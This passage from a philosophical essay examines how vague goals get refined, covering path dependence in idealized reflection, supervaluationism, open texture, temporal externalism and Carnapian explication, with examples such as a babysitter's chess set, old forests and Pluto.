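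| Order of arguments | Verdict on the chess set |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | In the box |
| A, C, B | In the box |
| B, A, C | In the box |
| B, C, A | In the box |
| C, A, B | Out |
| C, B, A | Out |

In every row, the babysitter has heard all the arguments and made no logical errors. "What she would conclude after hearing all the arguments" therefore has two answers, and the theory needs a further standard for choosing between them.

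An "all paths" standard counts a verdict as correct only if every order leads to it. This standard leaves the chess set open but can still settle other cases. If all six orders led her to leave out the dog's bone, the goal would exclude the bone, although her original instruction left that open.

Under a "most paths" standard, the chess set goes in the box, by four orders to two. That result depends on how one counts arguments. If someone splits C into two arguments, one about who owns the set and one about who plays with it, there are 24 possible orders. Half of them begin with an argument for leaving the set out, so the result is a tie. If C is split into three, 72 of the 120 possible orders leave the set out, even though nothing about chess or the babysitter has changed. A defender could weight the paths by how likely each one is, but would then have to explain why a more likely path is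 also more authoritative.

An "actual path" standard uses whatever order the arguments actually come up in. It always gives an answer, but the answer may depend on which parent phones first. Two babysitters with the same instructions and habits of thought could then have goals that cover different things. If nobody ever raises argument C, there is no actual path through all three arguments, and the standard must specify which path she would have taken.

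The example assumes that first impressions persist. Experiments on order effects and simulations of reflective equilibrium address whether human reflection works like this.

The order of the procedure's steps also matters. Yudkowsky's AI would ask which of his desires Fred wants it to take into account before asking what those desires imply. An online post commenting on *CEV* discusses the tension between agreement and extrapolation. For humanity as a whole, it recommends a different order, working out what people jointly want now and only then extrapolating it. Yudkowsky would let the AI try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement. If that failed too, he would have the AI conclude that humanity wants nothing in the relevant sense.

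### First kisses

Railton's A+ has to know vividly what each option would be like. Between 1988 and 1995, Velleman (1988), Rosati (1995), Loeb and Sobel published articles doubting that anyone could have such knowledge. Rosati calls theories like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts and says that they apparently solve the problem of comparing very different lives, because an advisor who had surveyed all of a person's possible lives could say which was best.

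Sobel's example is a first kiss. Suppose the advisor has to compare all the first kisses a person might have. After the first few, the advisor can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone. Erasing the advisor's memory each time would not solve the problem, because somebody still has to hold all the experiences in mind at the end to compare them. Creating a separate advisor for each kiss would produce many advisors, who may disagree.

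Sobel also worried about the opposite case, in which the advisor succeeds too well. An advisor used to a vastly richer existence might think the ordinary person's life so limited that death would be better. Railton's instruction to take up A's position is meant to help, but it doesn't guarantee that the advisor will see an ordinary life as the person living it does.

The importance of this objection depends on the goal. An advisor can decide about a chess set without surveying every possible life. The objection is much stronger against a goal such as "give my daughter a good life", because the gaps in that goal concern the experiences that an advisor could not have side by side.

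### Enoch's watch

David Enoch raised a different difficulty in 2005, which Sobel explains with an analogy from Enoch's article. People check the battery in a watch because the watch is supposed to track the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, any reading would be right and a fresh battery would not improve it. Enoch thinks the same applies to an agent's responses. If they determine what is valuable, there seems to be no reason to improve them first. If there is a reason, it is probably that they track something independent, which the theory denies.

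Enoch concludes that defenders of the view have two bad options. They can rely on people's actual desires, which fits the spirit of the theory but gives absurd results when people are misinformed. Or they can idealize those desires, which gives better results but looks like an adjustment made only to get those results.

Sobel replies that information has its own purpose, which is to give the agent an accurate forecast of what an option would be like. A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing. Sobel compares the procedure to an ice cream test in which the testers cleanse the taster's palate, keep hunger constant and vary the order of the flavors. They have good reasons for each step, although they have no independent idea of which flavor the taster ought to prefer. *Normative Reasons*, another reply to Enoch, makes a similar point about color.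 Even if being red consists in looking red to observers, we can still specify the conditions under which their responses count.

Enoch himself exempts theories that openly propose to reform our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel observes that many leading defenders had offered their theories as such reforms. Others avoid the question by denying that an account of welfare needs idealization. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) cites the philosopher Eden Lin as one of them.

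Sobel's reply seems right about information, because Fred has an obvious reason to prefer the verdict of a Fred who knows where the diamond is. But the reply doesn't extend easily to the other improvements philosophers have proposed. A judge can forecast accurately without being free of passion, as Firth's observer is, or being the person Fred wishes he were. The reply doesn't remove path dependence either. The testers vary the order of the flavors because a lingering taste of toothpaste distorts the first one, and the taste of the ice cream is a fact that they can present more or less accurately. To treat the order of the babysitter's arguments as a similar distortion, someone would need to know how much each argument deserves to count apart from its place in the sequence, which is what her reflection was supposed to determine.

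### Who chooses the procedure?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pressed this problem in 2021, although he also called a version of the view something like his best guess about the nature of value. One of his examples is a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the novel may consider it brainwashing, but would consider it an insight after reading it. The verdict therefore depends heavily on whether the altruist's ideal counterpart has read the novel, and "full information" seems to include every novel.

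Full information may also require more than people usually imagine. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favorite world consists of patterns of light that compute something he cannot understand. This being tells him that creating a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a volition at long distance. Carlsmith cannot tell whether such a being has discovered what he really values or has become something else. He also doubts that there is a fact of the matter, since the theory has no independent truth about his values to compare the being with.

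A defender could try to separate good procedures from bad ones by appealing to the facts alone, to the agent's actual attitudes, or to the agent's idealized attitudes. Carlsmith finds problems with each. The facts alone don't settle how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition about a case. In physics, one can ask which weighting has led to true theories, but here the weighting is supposed to make an answer true.

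The agent's actual attitudes might determine which method of reflection to use, since some people have views about how they want to reflect. But people can be as torn about methods as they are about cases. Relying on their present views would also mean that those views could not be wrong. A man who trusts a certain way of reasoning, and then learns that it would lead him to abandon his family, may reasonably doubt the method instead of his commitment to his family. He could not do so if his current opinion of the method were final.

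That leaves the attitudes the agent would have after idealization, but another procedure must produce those, and someone has to choose that procedure too. A defender can stop the regress by requiring that the agent a procedure produces would choose the same procedure again. This requirement is too easy to satisfy, because anyone able to brainwash a person into valuing only paperclips could presumably also make the person grateful for the brainwashing.

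Yudkowsky anticipated part of this in 2004. He agrees that it is useless to ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser, because the question already uses the word. But he thinks you can ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. That slightly wiser version of you can then choose the next definition, and the process may reach a steady state. In symbols, each procedure Iₙ, applied to the agent, selects the next one, Iₙ₊₁, and a steady state is a procedure that selects itself.

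This avoids the circle, because every step starts from something already defined, but it doesn't ensure that reflection has only one endpoint. An agent who gives great weight to simple rules, when asked how to reflect, may well choose the simple rule "always follow simple rules" and keep her method. Another agent, who trusts her judgment of particular cases, may look at some cases where simple rules went wrong and become more confident in her own method. An agent undecided between these methods could end up with either, depending on where its designer starts it. Yudkowsky writes that different starting definitions may settle into different stable endpoints or may all converge, and he is content with several endpoints as long as each leads to a good place to live. That is sensible for an engineer, but it gives up the claim that reflection uncovers one correct answer.

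### How much agreement is enough?

A defender can give up that claim and keep most of the view, because reasonable procedures may disagree about many things and still agree about others. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. If none of the plausible ones would, then spending his resources on bricks would be a mistake by his own standards, even though no single idealized self determines those standards.

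Some defenders add that we should not expect a theory of value to be more precise than value itself. A theory of heaps that gave an exact answer for every pile of sand would be suspect for that reason. Similarly, a theory that leaves some goals partly open may be describing them correctly.

Partial agreement among reasonable procedures can rule out most of the babysitter's sixteen completions. Suppose every reasonable procedure, in every order, leads her to leave out the dog's bone and the model car and to treat chess and checkers alike, but some put both games in the box and others leave both out. Two completions remain, and the only open choice is whether to include the games. If she puts the bone in the box, she makes a mistake that a better-informed version of herself would correct, but including both games or leaving both out would not be a mistake of that kind.

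Yudkowsky's caution about distance is consistent with this view. Ruling out a bad action takes less agreement than choosing a particular good one, because idealized agents who prefer different outcomes may all reject the same disaster. An AI that acted only on what these agents agree on could avoid many catastrophes without knowing which of several good futures its makers would prefer.

But the size of the overlap depends on which procedures count as reasonable. It may be large if the list includes only careful reflection of a familiar kind, but it shrinks, and might disappear, if the list also includes galaxy-sized minds and persuasive novels. A defender of the view can exclude the stranger procedures only by judging what good reflection is, and the facts about the agent do not seem to force that judgment. For this reason Carlsmith prefers to treat his idealized selves as advisors whom he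 may trust to different degrees. On this approach, the babysitter can consult all six versions of herself about the chess set, but she still has to decide how far to trust each one.

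## The view that several refinements are equally admissible

Suppose a government agency has the goal "protect old forests". Everyone agrees that a 250-year-old forest is old and an 80-year-old one is not. Three ecologists each propose an exact rule, counting a forest as old if it is at least 120, 150 or 200 years old. All three rules are consistent with every verdict the agency has given and with the accepted principle that any forest older than an old forest is also old. On the view that several refinements are equally admissible, none of these rules is the one correct reading of the goal.

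### Why nothing may select one

If 150 years were the right cut-off, some fact would have to make it right. The agency's past verdicts cannot, because they fit all three rules, and ordinary English usage is no more exact. Natural boundaries may not settle the matter, because there may be several. Suppose rare lichens return to a forest at about 120 years and hole-nesting owls at about 200. Both changes are real, and the meaning of "old" gives no reason to choose one over the other. Reflection may not settle it either, because an official's verdict, like the babysitter's on the chess set, may depend on which consideration comes first.

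The agency could adopt a tie-breaking rule, such as "take the middle value" or "take the value that protects the most forest", but the original goal doesn't determine which rule to use.

Given this argument, anyone who favors 150 should be able to name something about the agency or the world that would have been different if the answer were 120. The argument doesn't rule out a hidden boundary of the kind epistemicists believe in. Fine describes vagueness as a "deficiency of meaning", and he thinks speakers can fix it by deciding to extend a word's meaning without changing what it already meant.

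### Truth on every precisification

On Fine's account, now known as supervaluationism, a claim is true while the gap is still open if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If the three ecologists' rules are the only admissible ones, the results are as follows.

| Claim | Cut-off 120 | Cut-off 150 | Cut-off 200 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
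| A 250-year-old forest counts | True | True | True | True |
| A 130-year-old forest counts | True | False | False | Indeterminate |
| A 160-year-old forest counts | True | True | False | Indeterminate |
| If a 130-year-old forest counts, so does a 140-year-old one | True | True | True | True |
| A 130-year-old forest counts and a 140-year-old one does not | False | False | False | False |

The 160-year-old forest counts under two of the three rules, but a majority is not enough. The conditional in the fourth row is true under the 120-year rule because both forests count. It is also true under the other two rules because the 130-year-old forest doesn't count, which makes the "if" part false.

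The last two rows show why Fine rejects the simpler idea of treating "indeterminate" as a third truth value. On that approach, the truth values of a sentence's parts determine the truth value of the whole. "The 130-year-old forest counts" is indeterminate, and so are "the 140-year-old forest counts" and "the 140-year-old forest does not count." Joining the first claim to the second with "and" gives another indeterminate claim, but joining it to the third gives a falsehood. The difference comes from the link between the two forests, which Fine calls a penumbral connection, and a table of three truth values cannot represent it.

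These links constrain the agency even when its goal doesn't settle individual cases. It can protect the 130-year-old forest or not without violating the goal. But if it protects that forest because of its age and denies that the 140-year-old one is old enough, it is mistaken on every reading of the goal.

Under supervaluationism, the sentence "there is an age at which a forest becomes old from one year to the next" is true, because each rule sets such an age. Many people find this hard to accept, since each rule sets a different age and so no particular age makes the sentence true. Fine admits that classical logic can look wrong for vague words, and he offers an analogy with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone fishing, and someone says that he either went to the bank or did not. The sentence is true whether "bank" means a riverbank or a place that holds money, although neither half is true on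 both meanings. An epistemicist would also accept the sentence about forests, but would think that one particular age makes it true.

### How many precisifications are admissible?

A fourth ecologist might propose 110 years and a fifth 105. Eventually the proposals become too low to be admissible, because a cut-off of 80 would include a forest that clearly isn't old. Suppose the lowest admissible cut-off is exactly 107. The goal then still has a sharp line, between forests that clearly don't count and forests whose status is indeterminate. This is the problem of higher-order vagueness, which arises because the term "borderline case" itself has borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding more categories between true and false only delays the sharp line.

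Fine replies that "admissible" is itself vague and should be treated the same way. Suppose two lists of admissible cut-offs are acceptable, one with 120, 150 and 200 years and the other with 110, 150 and 200. A 130-year-old forest is indeterminate on both lists, so it is definitely a borderline case. A 115-year-old forest clearly fails on the first list but is indeterminate on the second, so it is a borderline case of a borderline case. If it is also unclear which lists are acceptable, one can consider sets of lists, then sets of those sets.

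Fine finds no natural place to stop adding levels of vagueness. Either the levels eventually end, and whatever still looks borderline counts as clearly borderline, or what the language means is itself vague. He doesn't claim to have a convincing answer, and suspects that our intuitions fail after the second or third level. According to the encyclopedia, other philosophers call higher-order vagueness an illusion.

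Higher-order vagueness is a serious problem for a complete theory of truth, but it is less of a problem for the claim that refinement can branch. That claim requires only two admissible refinements, and doubts about a cut-off of 110 years are no reason to reject 120 or 200. The link between the 130-year-old forest and the 140-year-old one also still holds, because it holds for any cut-off. However, the agency can no longer say exactly which forests its goal leaves open.

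Fine has since become dissatisfied with supervaluationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a challenge he raised in 2020 to the possibility of a borderline case. He now thinks indeterminacy belongs to a range of cases together, never to a single case. If he is right, it was a mistake to call the 130-year-old forest indeterminate by itself, but this doesn't make any one age the correct cut-off.

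### Cases nobody foresaw

Suppose the agency sets the minimum age at 150 years by decree. A company later learns to transplant mature trees and covers a bare hillside with 200-year-old oaks in one summer. The trees are old enough, but the forest is only a few months old, and nobody who wrote the rule had thought about whether to measure the age of the trees or of the forest.

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for this kind of gap. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies.

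In Waismann's first example, someone says there is a cat next door, goes to look, strokes the animal and hears it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life in conditions where an ordinary cat would stay dead. We could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. People have almost no trouble deciding which of the animals they meet are cats, so the word may have no borderline cases today. But their past use of the word doesn't settle what to call this animal.

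Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture, because people can write rules only for possibilities they have thought of. Fine draws roughly the same distinction. If everyone had either a full head of hair or none, "bald" would have no borderline cases, but it would still be vague because it could have them.

Followers of Putnam and Kripke reply that some words, such as "gold", refer to natural kinds, so later science can settle any new case. Waismann also used gold as an example, imagining a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on whether nature has ready-made divisions, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, for example, while biologists have more reason to group them with oranges. The reply is also of little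 help with "toy" or "old forest", which are not obviously names for natural kinds.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* also objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. If I can't be certain that the animal next door will never become a giant, I lack knowledge about the animal, which alone doesn't show that the word "cat" has a gap in its meaning. The objection seems fair against some of Waismann's wording. But someone who had watched the animal grow into a giant and knew everything about its biology could still wonder whether to call it a cat.

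Open texture makes it harder to count refinements. Two officials may both accept the 150-year rule and agree about every existing forest, even though one means the age of the trees and the other means the age of the forest. They have different refinements of the goal, and they might not discover this until someone plants the hillside.

### Speakers who may go either way

On Fine's account, a warden who calls the 130-year-old forest old says something that isn't true. Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, is more permissive. He thinks that in some cases a competent speaker can say either that a vague word applies or that it doesn't. He observes that what a vague word covers depends on the comparison class, so a man can be tall for an accountant and short for a professional basketball player. He argues that it also varies during a conversation, even when the comparison class stays the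 same.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Vagueness in Context* says that Shapiro took two main ideas from the philosopher Diana Raffman: that vague words depend on context in this way, and that a competent speaker's judgment about a borderline case determines whether the word applies. If two wardens agree to call the 130-year-old forest old, then it is old for the purposes of their conversation, and so is the 140-year-old one. Wardens in the next valley could decide the opposite, and neither pair would be mistaken.

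This resembles the view that ideal reflection determines what a goal covers, because in both cases a judgment makes the answer correct. But Shapiro's judges are ordinary speakers, and their judgments do this only in borderline cases, so they cannot make the 80-year-old forest old by calling it old.

Shapiro's answer to higher-order vagueness is that what looks like second-order vagueness in a word is really ordinary vagueness in the phrase "competent speaker". Bobzien's *In Defense of True Higher-Order Vagueness* disputes this.

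### The islanders and the airplane

If speakers may adopt either refinement, an accident can decide which one they adopt. The philosopher Mark Wilson gave an example in his 1982 paper "Predicate Meets Property", and Jackman (1999) adapts it in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*.

A community called the Druids lives on an isolated island where all the birds fly and nothing else does. Their word "ave" applies to these birds. They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things, and nothing they have said or done makes one belief more central than the other.

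An islander named Edwin sees an airplane in the sky and calls it an ave because it flies. When it lands, he discovers that it isn't alive and concludes that not all aves are living things. If he had first seen the airplane on the ground, he would have said it was not an ave because it wasn't alive, and when it took off he would have concluded that some things other than aves can fly.

Edwin learns the same facts in both versions, but "ave" ends up meaning "flying thing" in the first and "bird" in the second. An islander with the goal "protect the aves" would guard the airplane in the first version and ignore it in the second. In both versions, Edwin believes he has always meant what he now means by "ave", and that one of his old beliefs about aves was false. Someone's impression that they have discovered what a concept covered all along is therefore weak evidence that the concept had only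 one correct refinement.

Jackman also discusses a real case from Wilson. Around 1820, naturalists named a type of zebra from Kenya "Grant's zebra". A few years later they named a different-looking type from present-day Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They then found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi River, where one gradually shades into the other, and that both are one species. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species.

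Wilson's later work suggests that some everyday physical concepts also depend on the path people take in extending them to new cases. *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages* (Brandom, 2007) describes Wilson's account of hardness. People test plastics by squeezing them, ceramics by scratching them and metals by striking them, and these tests do not always agree. For a material with intermediate properties, the result can depend on whether people extend the tests for brittle materials or the tests for soft ones. There may then be no straightforward fact about which of two samples is harder.

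### Can later use fix the earlier meaning?

According to Jackman, Wilson himself suggested that "ave" at first referred partly to birds and partly to flying things. On this analysis, which works much like Fine's, "some aves are tasty" was true before the airplane came because it is true on both readings. "All aves lay eggs" was neither true nor false, and the word's meaning changed once Edwin settled on one reading.

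Jackman instead defends temporal externalism, the view that later use can help determine what a word meant earlier. On this view, if Edwin comes to use "ave" for birds, then he meant birds by it years before he saw an airplane. Jackman argues that anyone who accepts the externalism of Putnam and Kripke has little reason to resist this, because they already accept that past use helps determine what a word means now. A linguistic practice extends through time, and it would be arbitrary to say that it stops with the speaker's latest sentence.

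The view doesn't require later events to cause earlier ones. If John buys a lottery ticket and his number comes up five days later, it becomes correct to say that he bought the winning ticket, although the draw had no effect on the purchase. Similarly, Jackman thinks that what "Grant's zebra" meant in 1820 was not yet settled at the time. The Kenyan zebras have striped feet but the Zimbabwean ones don't, so a naturalist who said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet was right, given how usage developed, but would have been wrong if the name had come to cover the whole species.

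Jackman limits how far later speakers can reinterpret earlier ones. A later use counts only if it preserves enough of the firmly held beliefs and applications that went with the word, and no rival preserves significantly more. English speakers once used "girl" for children of both sexes, and the narrower modern use doesn't show that they were wrong to apply it to boys. Later speakers can also make mistakes. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman adds that the view covers only changes people make for epistemic rather than pragmatic reasons. If the forest agency chose 150 years to save money, its choice would presumably not show what "old" had meant before.

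Temporal externalism holds that later use settles what earlier speakers meant, but it doesn't seem to rule out several equally admissible refinements. When Edwin first looks up at the airplane, he cannot consult the use that will settle the word, because his own decision is part of it. He will later be entitled to say that he meant this all along whichever reading he chooses, so that entitlement cannot show that his choice was correct. If the future is already fixed, there is already a fact about which reading will prevail. But that fact may depend on where an airplane happens to appear, and it doesn't make the prevailing reading a better account of what the islanders cared about.

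For example, suppose an island's people are divided. Those in the north first see airplanes overhead, those in the south first see one on the ground, and the two groups settle on different meanings for the same word. Jackman accepts that after such a split the earlier speakers meant nothing determinate by it. But if a storm had wiped out the southern village before the airplanes came, the same ancestors would have meant "flying thing" all along.

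Jackman could reply that Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth is just as strange. But in Putnam's case, the water was already in the lakes when people spoke about it, and a good enough chemist could have analyzed it. Before the airplanes arrived, no amount of research into the islanders or their surroundings would have favored one meaning of "ave" over another, unless the researchers could also predict how the first airplane would appear.

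The philosopher Gary Ebbs objects that adding future use never finishes the job, because there is an "ever-present possibility of branching". Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, sets out the problem as three claims that seem inconsistent:

- Meanings are completely determinate.
- At any time, usage is compatible with several meanings.
- Use determines meaning.

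Ebbs gives up the third claim. Jackman keeps all three by treating the first as a practical commitment, more like a promise than a prediction. He compares it to the law. Nobody believes that legislators have already settled every possible case, but a court must decide each case that comes before it, and it then applies the clarified rule to past acts. Speakers likewise commit themselves to settling new cases as they come up and to applying the results to what they said before. Jackman concedes that an outside observer may find that usage never produces completely determinate meanings.

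## The view that refinement replaces a concept to serve a purpose

A forest agency that cannot find one correct cut-off for "old" can still ask which cut-off would work best. Carnap designed explication for such questions and set it out most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the inexact concept the explicandum and its more exact replacement the explicatum.

Astronomers did this with "planet" in 2006, after finding icy bodies much like Pluto, including Eris, which is more massive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, the International Astronomical Union then defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. Pluto lost its status as a planet, and the other eight kept theirs. On Carnap's view, the astronomers adopted a concept that suited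 astronomy better, rather than discovering what "planet" had meant all along.

### Two steps and four criteria

Carnap's first step is to clarify which use of a word is meant. Someone working on "true" might explain that they mean the word as courts and scientists use it, not as in "a true friend". Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, quotes Carnap's complaint that philosophers often skip this step. They ask "What is justice?" and start answering before checking that the word is clear enough to work with.

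The next step is to introduce the explicatum by giving explicit rules for its use, often in a definition. Carnap judges the result by four criteria:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, although considerable differences are acceptable.
- Exactness: the rules for the new concept are exact and connect it to a system of other concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept appears in many general statements, such as scientific laws or logical theorems.
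- Simplicity: the new concept is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Each criterion is a matter of degree. Carnap thought it made no good sense to ask whether an explication was right or wrong, because explication starts from an inexact concept. He thought one could ask only whether it was satisfactory, and whether it was more satisfactory than the alternatives.

Carnap illustrates the criteria with fish. People once applied the word "fish" to animals that live in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with one that Carnap calls "piscis", which covers cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. He says they could have defined an equally exact concept, "piscis*", that still included whales. They chose piscis because the animals it covers have far more in common, so zoologists can make more general statements about them.

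Piscis excludes whales, which had been clear cases of fish, so it is not an admissible precisification of the old concept. Fine's account lets a refinement decide only borderline cases, but Carnap's also lets it reclassify clear ones if the gain in fruitfulness is large enough. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, adds that piscis would have been an improvement even if it were as vague as "fish". He therefore requires only that the new concept be no vaguer than the one it replaces, although Carnap asked for it to be more exact.

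Zoologists no longer use piscis. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, calls the example dated because biologists now exclude whales from the fish mainly because of their ancestry. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, point out that an explicatum can become the starting point for another explication.

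A concept that is fruitful for zoology may be bad for a goal. Suppose a coastal town has long had the goal "protect the fish in the bay", and everyone has always counted whales as fish. If the town council adopts piscis, the whales lose their protection, although the townspeople care about them as much as before. Zoologists wanted piscis to support general statements about animals, while the town wanted to keep certain animals alive.

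Brun's account allows for this difference. He reserves the word "explication" for replacements that serve a theory and treats it as one kind of conceptual re-engineering. Other kinds, such as Sally Haslanger's proposal to redefine "woman" in order to fight sexism, serve practical or social aims. In every kind, the new concept must be similar to an old one and useful for some purpose. Refining a goal usually serves a practical aim, so the new concept's usefulness should seldom be measured by how many scientific laws it supports.

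### One concept, two useful successors

Sometimes the best replacement for one concept is a pair of concepts. Scientists often say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, explains how he separated two explicata of this idea. Let P(H) be the probability of a hypothesis H before some evidence E comes in, and P(H|E) its probability given that evidence. Then

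- E absolutely confirms H if P(H|E) is above a chosen threshold, and
- E incrementally confirms H if P(H|E) > P(H).

With a threshold of 0.5, the two can give opposite answers.

| P(H) | P(H given E) | Absolute confirmation | Incremental confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a disease needs to know how probable the disease now is, while a researcher deciding whether an experiment helped a theory needs to know whether it raised the theory's probability, so each would make mistakes using the other's concept.

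The distinction also removes a paradox. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. In a simple version, let E be "it is raining in Lima" and H be "the Moon is made of cheese".

1. Learning E makes the combined claim "E and H" more probable, because one of its two parts is now certain. So E confirms "E and H".
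2. H follows from "E and H", and evidence that confirms a claim seems to confirm whatever follows from it.
3. So rain in Lima confirms that the Moon is made of cheese.

Step 1 is sound only for incremental confirmation, and step 2 is sound only for absolute confirmation. Suppose E has a probability of 0.1, H has a probability of 0.01, and the two are independent. When the rain starts, the probability of "E and H" rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, but remains far below the threshold, while the probability of H stays at 0.01.

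One could object that "confirm" was ambiguous, like "bank", and that Carnap found two old concepts instead of making two new ones. The encyclopedia itself pairs each explicatum with a different informal idea. Justus's example, the idea that an ecological community is stable, is harder to explain this way.

One of its explicata comes from the mathematics of changing systems. Let x(t) describe the community at time t, for example by listing the population of each species, and let x* be its equilibrium. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that

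if |x(t₀) − x*| < δ, then |x(t) − x*| < ε for all t ≥ t₀.

In words, the community will stay as close to equilibrium as anyone likes, provided the initial disturbance is small enough.

The ecologist David Tilman proposed a different measure, temporal stability, which amounts to

S = μ/σ,

where μ is the average total biomass of the community and σ is the standard deviation of that total over time. A meadow that averages 100 tons with a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. If the standard deviation is 25, it scores 4.

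A meadow that nothing has disturbed can score well on Tilman's measure for years, even though a slight disturbance would make it collapse. Another meadow may be Lyapunov stable but score badly because storms keep disturbing it. Justus finds drawbacks to both measures. Lyapunov stability has a well-developed theory but is extremely difficult to test in the field, since it concerns what happens over an indefinite time after a single disturbance. Temporal stability requires only measurements of biomass, but it leaves out how a community responds to disturbance, which seems essential to the idea of stability.

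He thinks several explicata can be worth having even when the original concept is not ambiguous. A park manager whose goal is "keep the meadow stable" therefore has to decide which kind of stability to aim for. Watering the meadow every dry summer would make its biomass vary less from year to year and raise its score on Tilman's measure, but might leave it just as likely to collapse once the watering stopped.

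### Computability and infinite size

Different replacements for the same concept sometimes agree. In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted an exact substitute for the idea of a calculation that a person could carry out by following fixed rules, given unlimited time and paper. Alonzo Church proposed a definition based on the lambda calculus, a notation for functions. Alan Turing independently proposed one based on a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Turing proved that the two definitions, though they look nothing alike, cover exactly the same functions. Kurt Gödel had developed a third definition from earlier work on recursion, and it covers those functions too.

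Agreement between people who worked separately is some evidence that the informal idea of computability already covered a fairly definite set of functions. But they also shared the purpose of finding out what rule-following could achieve in principle. Someone who needs to know what a computer can finish in a week needs a narrower concept, because some functions computable in Turing's sense would take longer than the age of the universe to compute.

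The concept of size had a different history. With finite collections, people rely on two principles:

- Matching: two collections have the same size if and only if their members can pair off one to one.
- Part and whole: a collection is larger than any part of it that leaves something out.

These principles conflict only when a collection is infinite. Each whole number n in 1, 2, 3, … can be matched with the even number 2n, so the matching principle implies that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. The part-whole principle implies that there are fewer even numbers, since they leave out the odd ones. So no exact concept of size can keep both principles for all infinite collections.

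In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor kept one-to-one matching as the test of whether two infinite collections are the same size, and his concept became standard. Kurt Gödel later argued that it was the only way to extend the idea of number to infinite collections. Vieri Benci and Mauro Di Nasso have since developed a theory of "numerosities" that instead keeps the principle that a whole is larger than any of its parts. In 2009, the philosopher Paolo Mancosu used numerosities and related theories to argue that Cantor's concept was not inevitable.

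Roughly, Benci and Di Nasso compare two collections of whole numbers by counting how many members each has up to a stopping point n, then letting n grow. For every n above zero, there are fewer even numbers than whole numbers. The comparison between even and odd numbers depends on n. Up to 10 there are five of each, but up to 11 there are five even numbers and six odd ones. The theory therefore needs a further choice about which stopping points count, so the concept can again be refined in more than one way. Some choices give equally many even and odd numbers, and others give exactly one more odd number.

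Cantor's concept is far more fruitful, in Carnap's sense, because much of modern set theory depends on it. Conveniently, relabeling a collection also never changes its size by Cantor's measure. On the numerosity approach, adding 1 to every member of 1, 2, 3, … gives 2, 3, 4, …, which is smaller. But an agent that wants to help as many people as possible, in a universe with infinitely many people in a numbered line, might prefer numerosities, because by Cantor's measure it would help just as many people by helping every second person as by helping everyone.

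### Does replacement change the subject?

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that someone who answers a question about an everyday concept by introducing a scientific one has changed the subject. He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to a person who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, thinks critics have oversimplified this objection. Strawson reasoned that concepts depend on the purposes people use them for, and that scientific purposes are much narrower than everyday ones. A scientific concept may therefore avoid a philosophical puzzle only because it no longer serves the purposes that gave rise to the puzzle. Strawson also expected a solution to explain why people had been puzzled.

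Carnap replied that there is no sharp line between everyday and scientific concepts, and that people often only believe they know how to use their words. He cited Zeno's paradoxes. A runner must cover half the track, then half of what remains, and so on without end, so it seems that the runner can never finish. The solution requires the mathematics of infinite series, in which

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

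so infinitely many stages can add up to a finite distance. Carnap thought that the everyday notions behind the puzzle could not have solved it.

He also compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs but too crude for some. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist of avoiding questions about pocketknives by using a microtome, which cuts very thin slices. According to Österblom, even Patrick Maher, who defends explication, finds this comparison weak. The person Strawson has in mind wants to understand the everyday concept itself, whereas the bacteriologist had no question about the pocketknife.

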